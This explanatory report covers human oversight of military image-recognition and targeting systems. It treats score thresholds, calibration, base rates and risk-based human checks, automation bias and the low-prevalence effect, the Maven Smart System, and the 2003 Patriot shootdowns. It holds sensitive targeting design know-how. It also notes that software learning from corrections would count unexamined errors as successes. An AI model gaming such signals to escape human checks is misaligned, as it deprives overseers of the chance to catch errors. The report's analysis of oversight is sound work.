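# Human oversight of military recognition systems: monitoring them, confirming their assessments and correcting what they have learned

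## What the operator supervises

Human oversight of military recognition systems is the work of catching the systems' mistakes before anyone acts on them and preventing the same mistakes from recurring. A recognition system takes sensor data, such as a drone photograph or a satellite radar image, and gives each object in it a probable identity, such as a tank, a radar station or a fishing boat. Armed forces use the results to track an opponent's units, point other sensors and choose targets. Because each identity is only probable, an operator watches the output and can accept, reject or correct it. Analysts and engineers elsewhere maintain the data and software behind it.

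### One detection, from sensor to screen

In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a farmyard where a water-drilling rig is parked. The rig is a truck with a long steel mast folded along its back, and from above it looks much like a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

The camera delivers a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The recognition model, the trained software at the centre of the system, turns this grid into features. These are numbers that measure edges and corners at first and, in later stages of the calculation, larger patterns such as a row of wheels or a long cylinder. In modern systems, the features come from training rather than being written by hand. Engineers run many thousands of labelled images through the model while an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers, until its labels mostly match the ones people supplied.

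The next step is comparison, and there are two common ways to do it, which many systems combine. In a learned classifier the comparison is part of the model itself. The model computes a raw number z for every label on its list and converts these into scores that add up to one, usually with the softmax formula:

score of label i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j)

If the list has three labels, and the raw numbers for the rig are 3.1 for "rocket launcher", 1.5 for "crane truck" and −0.2 for "bus", the scores are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. The other way is to compare the features with stored descriptions of known objects, called signatures, and return the closest one. A typical measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. A signature may describe an object's shape, heat pattern,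 radar reflection or radio emissions.

Either way, the result is a detection with a position, a label and a score, here "rocket launcher, 0.81". The score can be read as an 81% chance that the truck is a launcher only if engineers have checked past scores against what the objects turned out to be and adjusted the scores to fit. In the farmyard the score is badly misleading, because "drilling rig" is not on the model's list and the formula divides the full score among labels that are all wrong.

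The last step is the threshold, the score above which a detection goes to the operator. With a threshold of 0.70, a detection that scores higher appears on the screen as a box marked "rocket launcher". If it had scored 0.69, the operator would have seen a farmyard with no box, or more likely no picture at all. Engineers call the whole process automatic target recognition. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, has a chapter on it.

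### Automatic, autonomic, autonomous

*Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), an Australian Defence Force planning paper, calls systems of this kind "autonomic" and places them between two better-known classes.

An automatic system follows fixed rules. Vine's example is an air defence system in a self-defence mode, which fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless a person overrides it. An autonomic system carries out a task that people have defined, within guidelines they have set, but responds to stimuli "in a probabilistic manner". Vine's example is the photo-tagging function on social media sites, which finds a face, looks for a probable match among the faces on file and attaches a name, which a person can override. An autonomous system starts from a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. In 2020 Vine thought that perhaps no machine fully met this definition,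 and offered the game-playing program AlphaZero as the nearest thing. That judgement is now dated, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes software agents, now in wide use, that carry out many steps without explicit programming for each.

An automatic system watching the farmyard might raise an alert for any vehicle longer than nine metres inside a marked zone. An autonomic system shows "rocket launcher, 0.81" on the screen, as it does for every score above the threshold. An autonomous system tasked with finding launchers might send the drone back for a second pass, or leave the farmyard and search a nearby wood.

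Testers can feed an automatic system a set of inputs and confirm that it responds as designed, and the result holds until somebody changes the rules. With an autonomic system, as Vine points out, they can verify the algorithm and still get a different outcome later because the data it draws on has changed. The system could label the same farmyard differently next month. Somebody therefore has to keep monitoring an autonomic system after it passes its acceptance test.

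"Autonomic" is not a settled military term, though. Laird (2021), in *Shaping the Way Ahead for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, reported a talk in which Commodore Michael Turner, whose branch had produced the Australian concept, illustrated the word with the example of an image recognition system that holds the signatures of enemy vehicles. A human operator confirms the system's assessments and adds further signatures, which is the sense needed here. But Laird's account lists Aegis, a combat system for warships, as autonomic, while Vine classes automated air defence as automatic. A paper on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, found the three classes "difficult to specify clearly" in an earlier army strategy. *Aligning for advantage*, a December 2025 report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, urged Australia's defence department to update its guidance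 and concepts.

Other countries do not use the middle category. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) defines only automated systems, whose rules make their output predictable, and autonomous systems, which can choose a course of action from several alternatives. It acknowledges that there is no universally agreed boundary between the two. Image recognition fits neither definition well, because its output cannot be predicted from a set of rules and it does not choose a course of action. In computing, "autonomic" usually means self-managing. IBM popularised that use in 2001 for computers that configure and repair themselves, by analogy with the autonomic nervous system.

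### Three stores of information

A wrong box on the operator's screen can come from any of three places, and people often confuse them. Each needs a different repair.

The first is the recognition model. It stores what it has learned in often millions of numbers, with no entry for "rocket launcher" that an analyst could edit. If the model classifies drilling rigs as launchers, engineers have to collect labelled pictures of rigs, retrain it and test the new version, which may be worse at something else.

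An analyst can edit the signature library directly, adding an entry for the drilling rig or deleting one that a colleague made from a mislabelled photograph, and the next comparison will reflect the change. If the signatures consist of features that the recognition model computed, whoever installs a new model must recompute the library, because the new model produces different features. The model, its training data and the signature library together make up the learned knowledge base.

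The target database is the official record of places and objects: what stands at a location, what it is used for and when somebody last checked. It can be wrong even when recognition works correctly. Suppose a record lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers have left and a clinic has moved in. A model that labels the roof "large building" is correct, but the label does not show that the building's use has changed. Someone with the authority to change the record has to correct it, and every copy held by other systems then has to be updated.

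In the simplest design, when the operator in the farmyard case clicks "reject", only that one box on that one screen changes. The model still gives rigs a high score for "rocket launcher", the library still has no rig in it, and if a colleague has already entered the farm in the target database as a launcher site, that entry stays there.

### Words for error

Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles in one day, 20 of which are rocket launchers. The system displays 30 detections labeled as rocket launchers, and 15 of them are correct.

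| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A detection that is wrong | The drilling rig, one of 15 that day |
| Miss | A real object of interest that the system did not detect | A launcher under a net scores 0.40 and stays off the screen, one of five |
| Base rate | The share of all observed objects that really are of the kind sought | 20 vehicles in 1,000, or 2% |
| Precision | The share of detections that are correct | 15 in 30, or 50% |
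| Ground truth | What an object really was, established independently of the system's output | A patrol visits the farm and finds a drilling rig |
| Drift | A fall in accuracy because the world has changed since training, or since somebody made the record | Crews weld cages over their launchers, and a model trained on bare ones misses more |

The system mislabelled only 15 of the 980 other vehicles, but because the base rate is low, those 15 make up half of the day's detections. The operator has a chance of spotting these errors because they appear on the screen, whereas the five misses produce no detection to check.

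Ground truth is the hardest item in the table to obtain, because in wartime nobody visits most of the places that drones photograph. A second detection by the same model does not count as ground truth, since it may repeat the first mistake. An operator's approval is weak evidence because the operator read the label before looking at the picture.

### Where the operator stands

A person can oversee a machine's actions in three ways. In the first, the system waits for a person's approval before acting, with the human "in the loop". In the second, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, "on the loop". In the third, a person sets the limits beforehand, starts the system and reviews the results afterwards. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) uses "out of the loop" for machines in which nobody can intervene. Vine's label for this end of the scale is "human starts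 the loop", a useful reminder that somebody chose the task and its limits.

In practice, approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A distracted operator delays the action if the system needs approval, but lets it through if they only have a veto. Review afterwards comes too late to change the action, but a reviewer with a month of detections can see errors that no single operator would notice on one shift, such as the system labelling drilling rigs as launchers a dozen times.

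Scharre argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one specifies the function. The operator's role also has to be specified by function. Vine describes an imaginary aircraft that illustrates this. It flies its mission on its own, but a human supervises take-off and landing. Its sensor software classifies objects by comparing them with intelligence databases loaded before the flight, then presents the classifications to an operator, who can correct them. The aircraft fires only after human confirmation, and does not fire if the radio link fails.

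An officer who approves every strike is in the loop for strikes, but out of the loop for the earlier step in which the software drops every detection below a threshold of 0.70. The officer may not know that this step happens. The UK Ministry of Defence warned of a related problem, in which AI filters information until only one rational choice remains, "leading to the illusion of a human made decision".

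### The Maven Smart System

Much of the public evidence on these questions concerns one product, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting and command software. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a government-owned platform, developed by the company Palantir, that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds. A May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 all the combatant commands were using it, and commanders who once waited hours for satellite images were getting them in minutes with detections already marked, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026). It has also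 spread to logistics and budgeting, so recognition is now only one of its functions. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000, and that Stanley credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defense secretary had ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal and lasting acquisition program, by the end of the fiscal year. The whole Marine Corps gained access on October 1, and on November 27 Poland bought five years' use for about $300 million (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*). In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts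 want it to tell the public more, as it used to.

### Monitor, confirm, correct

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's actions are used for further training. Mitchell and colleagues write about software agents, but the operator of a military recognition system has all three jobs, often in the same shift and at the same screen.

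They correspond to the three tasks of oversight. Monitoring means watching the stream of detections, and the gaps in it, for signs that something has gone wrong. Confirming means deciding that a particular assessment is correct before anyone acts on it. In the farmyard case, this requires finding some evidence about the truck other than the label. Correcting means recording that an assessment or a database entry is wrong, along with the right answer if somebody knows it, and getting that record into whichever of the three stores caused the error.

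Turner told his audience that a recognition system can improve as its data grows. This depends on the data being correct. In Vine's imaginary aircraft, the sensor software limits its own learning when a lost radio link keeps the operator from confirming categories, so that incorrect data does not bias it.

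## Deciding what reaches the operator

The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and drone imagery, says its recognition models produce millions of detections a day (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). At 30 seconds each, an analyst would need about 8,300 hours, or more than a thousand eight-hour shifts, to review one million detections. People can therefore look at only a small part of the output, and somebody has to choose which part, mainly by setting a threshold.

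### What a threshold trades

A threshold is hard to set because the scores of rocket launchers and other trucks overlap. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, uses the heights of boys and girls to explain the problem. Suppose a detector has to find the boys in a group by height alone. With a cut-off of 6 feet 3 inches, it picks out 5% of the boys and no girls. At 6 feet 1 inch, it picks out 20% of the boys and 1% of the girls, and at the lowest cut-off, 99% of the boys and 90% of the girls.

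Engineers plot such pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Moving the cut-off only moves the system along the curve, so to find more boys without picking out more girls, the designers need a better measurement than height. For this reason Dougherty calls a detection rate meaningless without its false alarm rate.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, d the share of real objects that the model detects, and f the share of all other objects on which it raises a false alarm, then

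precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a model screens 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. With a loose threshold, it detects 90% of the military objects and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. That gives 90 correct detections and 495 false ones, a precision of 15%. With a strict threshold, the rates might be 70% and 0.5%, which gives 70 correct detections and about 50 false ones. Precision rises to 58%, but the model misses 30 military objects instead of 10. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each detection needs about 4.9 hours to review the output of the loose setting and one hour for the strict one.

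The better choice depends on how much harm each error does. If a miss does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and the score p is a true probability, a detection is worth showing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is above F / (F + M). Planners who consider a missed launcher 20 times as bad as a wasted look should set the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.05. The threshold of 0.70 in the farmyard case makes sense only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. That is hard to defend when a false alarm takes up 30 seconds of an analyst's time, and easier when a detection leads quickly to an attack. False alarms do more harm when analysts are overloaded, because each one takes time from a real detection further down the queue.

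In Dougherty's figures for radar recognition, which predate today's learned models, algorithms raised about one false alarm per square kilometre when set to find 90% of targets, and about one per 50 square kilometres when set to find 50%. A planning example in the same study has an aircraft searching 4,000 square kilometres an hour. At that rate, the 90% setting would produce 4,000 false alarms an hour, which would take 33 hours to review, and the 50% setting would produce 80, which would take 40 minutes.

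False alarms also reduce the area that a sensor can cover if it has to break off its search for a closer look at each one. The study gives a formula for this:

effective search rate = a / (1 + a × q × t)

Here a is the normal search rate, q the number of false alarms per square kilometre and t the time in hours each closer look takes. If each look takes one minute, the area searched falls from 4,000 square kilometres to about 1,700 at the stricter setting and 59 at the looser one.

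### The same model in another theatre

In a region where only 1 object in 1,000 is military, the model with its loose threshold would still detect 90% of military objects and raise false alarms on 5% of the others, but its precision would fall below 2%.

| Threshold | Military objects in 10,000 | Correct detections | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% | 4.9 hours |
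| Strict | 100 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 58% | 1 hour |
| Loose | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1 | 1.8% | 4.2 hours |
| Strict | 10 | 7 | 50 | 3 | 12% | 0.5 hours |

The ratio of correct to false detections is b / (1 − b) multiplied by d / f, where b is the fraction of objects that are military, d is the fraction of military objects the model detects, and f is the fraction of other objects it mistakes for military ones. For half of the detections to be correct, d / f has to be 99 in the original region, where b is 1%, and 999 in the new one, where b is 0.1%. A model that detects 90% of military objects must therefore keep false alarms to 0.9% of other objects in the original region and 0.09% in the new one.

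This is easy to miss in published test results, because test sets often contain a far larger share of targets than the real world does. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, adapted eight publicly available image models to sort photographs of armoured vehicles into friend and foe. The best model classified 91% of its test photographs correctly. Of the 1,066 photographs in the full collection, 569 showed foes, a base rate of 53%. If the model errs equally often on both classes, a "foe" label is right 92% of the time at that base rate, but only 9% of the time where one vehicle in 100 is a foe. The test was also small. All eight reported accuracies match whole numbers of photographs out of 32, which suggests that the best model classified 29 of 32 correctly.

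*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input "sampled from a given distribution". It recommends measuring accuracy separately for each kind of object and comparing the training and validation data with data from the place where the system will work.

In a real move, the false alarm rate would probably change too, and a system that performed well over empty desert could become nearly useless over a town. Dougherty's figure of one false alarm per square kilometre covers only background clutter. At the same setting, the algorithms labelled half of all non-target vehicles as targets, and 90% of those that were about the size of a target. Ten ordinary trucks in a square kilometre would therefore add at least five false alarms to the one from the background.

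A unit that receives a system from another theatre needs local estimates of the base rate and the error rates before it relies on the old threshold. Analysts can label a random sample of local images without seeing the model's output, and engineers can run the model on the same images. This shows the false alarm rate fairly soon, but the detection rate takes much longer to estimate, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 objects contains only about three military ones.

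### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of detections with scores near 0.9 are correct. To check this, engineers take past detections with known ground truth, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct. If 200 detections in a group average 0.90 but only 140 (70%) are correct, the model is overconfident in that range by 20 percentage points.

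A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a constant T before applying the softmax formula. Engineers choose T so that the scores fit the ground truth as closely as possible. With T = 2, the drilling rig's raw numbers of 3.1, 1.5 and −0.2 become 1.55, 0.75 and −0.1, and its score for "rocket launcher" falls from 0.81 to 0.61. This is below the 0.70 threshold, so the rig would no longer appear on the screen. But the label is still wrong, and the same division lowers the scores of real launchers, some of which will also disappear unless somebody lowers the threshold.

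Calibration holds only in conditions like those in which engineers measured it, and a change in the base rate alone can make it inaccurate. Suppose that where 1 object in 100 is military, 90% of the objects that score 0.9 are military, which is odds of 9 to 1. Where 1 in 1,000 is military and nothing else differs, the odds shrink by a factor of about ten, to 0.89 to 1, so only 47% of the objects with that score are military. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in wartime they may have only a rough guess.

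Unfamiliar scenes are harder to correct for. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that learned from summer images of vehicles in the open and then receives winter images of partly hidden ones. As with the drilling rig, the softmax formula still divides the full score among the known labels, so an unfamiliar image can get a high score. New equipment can cause similar trouble. Dougherty mentions a programme that changed its sensor between development and production, after which the signatures it had collected at great expense worked less well.

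In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, writes that US intelligence and defence organisations have limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. Pierson thinks this is one reason analysts fall back on manual review.

### Abstaining and asking a person

Designers can add a rule that makes a recognition model abstain from labelling some cases. The system then either drops the case or sends it to a person. Dropping a case that contains a real launcher creates a miss that nobody sees, while sending it on takes some of an analyst's time.

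The simplest rule sends a detection to a person when its top score falls between, say, 0.40 and 0.70. Another does so when the two highest scores are close together. Neither rule catches the drilling rig, because its top score is 0.81 and the next highest, for "crane truck", is only 0.16. A rule based on distance is more likely to catch it. The software compares the picture's features with those of the training pictures and abstains if even the nearest ones are far away. But the rig looks so much like a launcher that its features may lie close to those of real launchers, in which case this rule fails too.

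Designers can also add a label such as "other vehicle" and train the model on rigs, cranes and buses. Dougherty considers training on non-target vehicles the surest way to reduce these false alarms, though it helps mainly with the kinds of objects included in the training data.

The system could also give a broader label when the model cannot tell the narrow ones apart. Pierson notes that intelligence analysts often need to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. The same uncertain detection could therefore appear on an analyst's map as "tank" and go to a targeting team as a question about which type of tank it is.

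### Tying human checks to confidence and risk

Lowrance and colleagues, writing at the US Army War College, extend this idea from a single detection to the whole queue of detections awaiting review. In a large war, satellites could deliver thousands of possible targets in a short time, and a mobile launcher can move or fire while its detection waits for an analyst. Checking every detection is not necessarily safe either, because an analyst with one hour for the 585 detections in the worked example has about six seconds for each.

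Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that decides, for every detection, how many of the steps between detection and attack need a human check. It has two inputs, the model's confidence and a risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. A commander might choose a low tolerance in a city full of civilians, and a high one in open terrain or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

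The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". This activates four rules, one for each combination, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each. Each rule outputs a level of human involvement, either minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1), and the controller takes the weighted average. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything in between means moderate. If the four rules output 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average would be 0.5 and the detection would get moderate involvement.

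At the maximum level of oversight, people verify the output of every step. At the moderate level, the software proceeds alone unless its confidence or its estimate of the risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a stringent test. At the minimum level, the software handles everything up to the final step, when an officer decides whether to authorise the attack. A human makes that decision at every level.

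This can go wrong in a case like the drilling rig. Elsewhere in the paper, a confidence of 80% counts as 85% "high" and 15% "moderate", and the rig's 0.81 would be split about the same way. Suppose the commander has set the tolerance to its highest level. The rule for high confidence and high tolerance calls for minimum involvement, so it adds nothing to the average. The rule for moderate confidence can add at most 0.15. The result therefore stays below 0.25, and no analyst re-inspects the photograph. The authorising officer receives the mistake as a finished proposal, with a target, a weapon and a risk estimate.

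Routing by confidence catches only the errors that have low scores. After a move to a region with fewer military objects, an assessment with a score of 0.9 may be right less than half the time, but the controller still treats it as high confidence. Lowrance and colleagues say designers can add further inputs. A measure of how unfamiliar the scene is would be an obvious candidate, though it would help only as far as it is reliable.

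Misses never enter the controller. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only analysts who check images without any cue from the model can find the misses. With the strict threshold in the original region, 30 military objects are among the 9,880 that the operator never sees. An analyst who samples these at random has to examine about 330 to find one, which takes 2.7 hours. Checking only objects just below the threshold is quicker but leaves out any launcher that the model scored near zero.

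Pierson would make machine detection the default and have analysts justify manual scanning as an exception, because machines do this triage faster and more consistently. This is a reasonable way to handle the volume of images, but it would discourage manual scanning, the only check that finds what the machine missed, unless the rules set aside time for analysts to check random samples. The samples should also include high-scoring detections, since otherwise only the authorising officer could catch the machine's confident errors.

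Lowrance and colleagues had not tested their controller and list experiments as future work. They also suggest that software could eventually learn when to involve people, using rewards and penalties based on whether a human had to correct its earlier decisions. This could make the weakness worse, because an error that nobody examines produces no correction, so the software would count it as a success.

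### Published accuracy of Maven

Choosing a sensible threshold requires measured error rates, and few of Maven's are public. The oldest figure dates from its first combat trials in late 2017. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, cites reporting by Defense One that after a week the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes a much rougher start in Somalia. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong. Both accounts could be true, because "accuracy" may refer to the share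 of real objects found or to the share of detections that are correct. In the worked example, the loose threshold finds 90% of the military objects, but 85% of its detections are wrong.

The best-known comparison with humans comes from Bloomberg in 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of it, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the same reporting, adds that the training data was weighted towards deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments. Neither account gives a false alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate precision or tell whether a looser threshold would have closed the gap with the soldiers. The figures also describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the system today.

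More recent official numbers mostly concern speed. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year, and that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. A team of 20 sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds per person for each decision. Whitworth also said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but then called the speed of reaching a prediction the best measure of the year.

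Writers in 2026 still disagree about whether the technology has made targeting more accurate. Pierson calls it mature and refers to models that outperform human-only workflows, but gives no figure. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in civilian deaths would not prove that accuracy fell, since deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where. To settle the matter, outsiders would need Maven's detection and false alarm rates at the thresholds units use, along with the base rate in each theatre. The full set of figures does not appear to be public.

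## Keeping the operator able to notice errors

Even with a well-chosen threshold, some detections on the operator's screen are wrong, and some real objects never appear there. The operator has to notice both problems while most of what the screen shows is right. Psychologists call it an error of commission when somebody follows a wrong answer from a machine, such as accepting "rocket launcher" for the drilling rig. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert, as with the launcher under a net that scored 0.40. Automation bias includes both kinds of error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, considers a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo a textbook example of this bias.

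A more reliable machine can make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists have studied how attention declines over a long watch since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators overlooked submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. But each double step lasted only a moment, while a photograph stays on the screen until the analyst moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out the same difference for X-ray screening.

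When images stay in view, the best-documented problem is that people miss rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered displays somewhat like baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The usual explanation, given in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before they report a target and also give up the search sooner.

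In their 2007 paper *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who missed a rare target had often seen it but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds in 1,400 displays each. Ten of the adults could not change their answers, and their miss rate rose from 10% when half of the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. The other ten could correct their previous answer, and their miss rate after corrections rose only from 4% to 10%. This rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, that is weak evidence that rarity had no effect. Still, an undo button is easy to add, and it would help an operator who clicks "no target" a moment too soon.

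It cannot help with an object that the operator never looked at. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for two letters, each of which appeared in 10% of displays. The students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked at the letter.

Professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Fleck and Mitroff point to an earlier laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity, so the size of the effect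 in expert work is uncertain.

People are also more likely to miss a particular type of object when that type is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a mobile game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who reliably spots the enemy's common launcher may therefore overlook a type that the enemy has only just brought to the front.

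The machine's mistakes also become rare as it improves. Suppose a model produces 10,000 detections, half of them wrong, and the operator overlooks 7% of the wrong ones, so 350 errors get through. If an improved model gets only 1% of its detections wrong and the operator overlooks 30% of those, 30 errors get through. The improved model is much safer to use, but the operator now catches 70% of its errors instead of 93%. This example extrapolates from the experiments, in which volunteers looked for objects, not wrong labels. If the extrapolation holds, a commander cannot assume that an operator who caught nearly every error of the old model will do the same with the new one.

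### Following the machine's answer

Kahn and colleagues tested errors of commission with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most of the ten rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and randomized whether the advice was right.

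The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer. When an AI gave the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials with correct advice, where following the advice could not cause an error. For trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated from the paper's statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

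Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill may also explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for the three years between the two surveys or for how seriously future officers take a question about enemy aircraft.

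Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew did not believe it. They also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure looks too high, because the calculation appears to include rounds in which the volunteer had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of trials it uses (516 for the cadets) is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

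The public sample came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Respondents changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations, and slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those who had misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answer after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Respondents most often followed a human analyst described as having "extensive testing and training". When the survey described the adviser as still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human.

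Volunteers changed their minds far more readily in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulation, they distinguished enemy combatants from civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed both their identification and their decision in most cases, and their performance fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, but they trusted a very human-looking robot slightly more than the least human-looking one.

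These reversal rates are not directly comparable with the 8% for cadets, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the volunteer. They also made their task uncertain on purpose, whereas the cadets could check the answer against the picture. Together with the harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, this suggests that people give up their own judgement more readily when they cannot see evidence for it. An operator looking at a blurred shape under trees is in a situation more like that of Holbrook's volunteers.

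What people say about trusting machines may not reliably predict how they act. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, many participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and nobody mentioned following its advice blindly. Holbrook's volunteers did not have to explain themselves in this way, and most of them reversed a decision to kill or spare someone on the advice of a machine that was choosing at random.

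Results from volunteers apply only partly to trained crews. The rare-item effect appears in both students and radiologists, so it probably affects military analysts too. The size of automation bias in crews is much less certain. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey has not worked with the same system for months or learned its quirks, has no commander waiting for an answer, and faces no consequences for a mistake. The survey also could not test errors of omission, because volunteers always gave their own answer before any advice appeared. The search experiments are the closest evidence on those errors, but they involve no recognition system.

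### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known case with real crews is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classifies radar tracks by fixed criteria such as speed and flight path, so in Vine's terms it is automatic rather than autonomic. But its crews, like the operator of a recognition system, had to decide whether to believe a label on a screen, and they had far less time to do so.

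On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the inquiry board traced the error to criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. These were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and tailored to the threat from Iraq.

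The crew's usual checks also failed. The battery sent out an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had broken down. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the other identification methods. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had little access to the wider picture of who was in the air.

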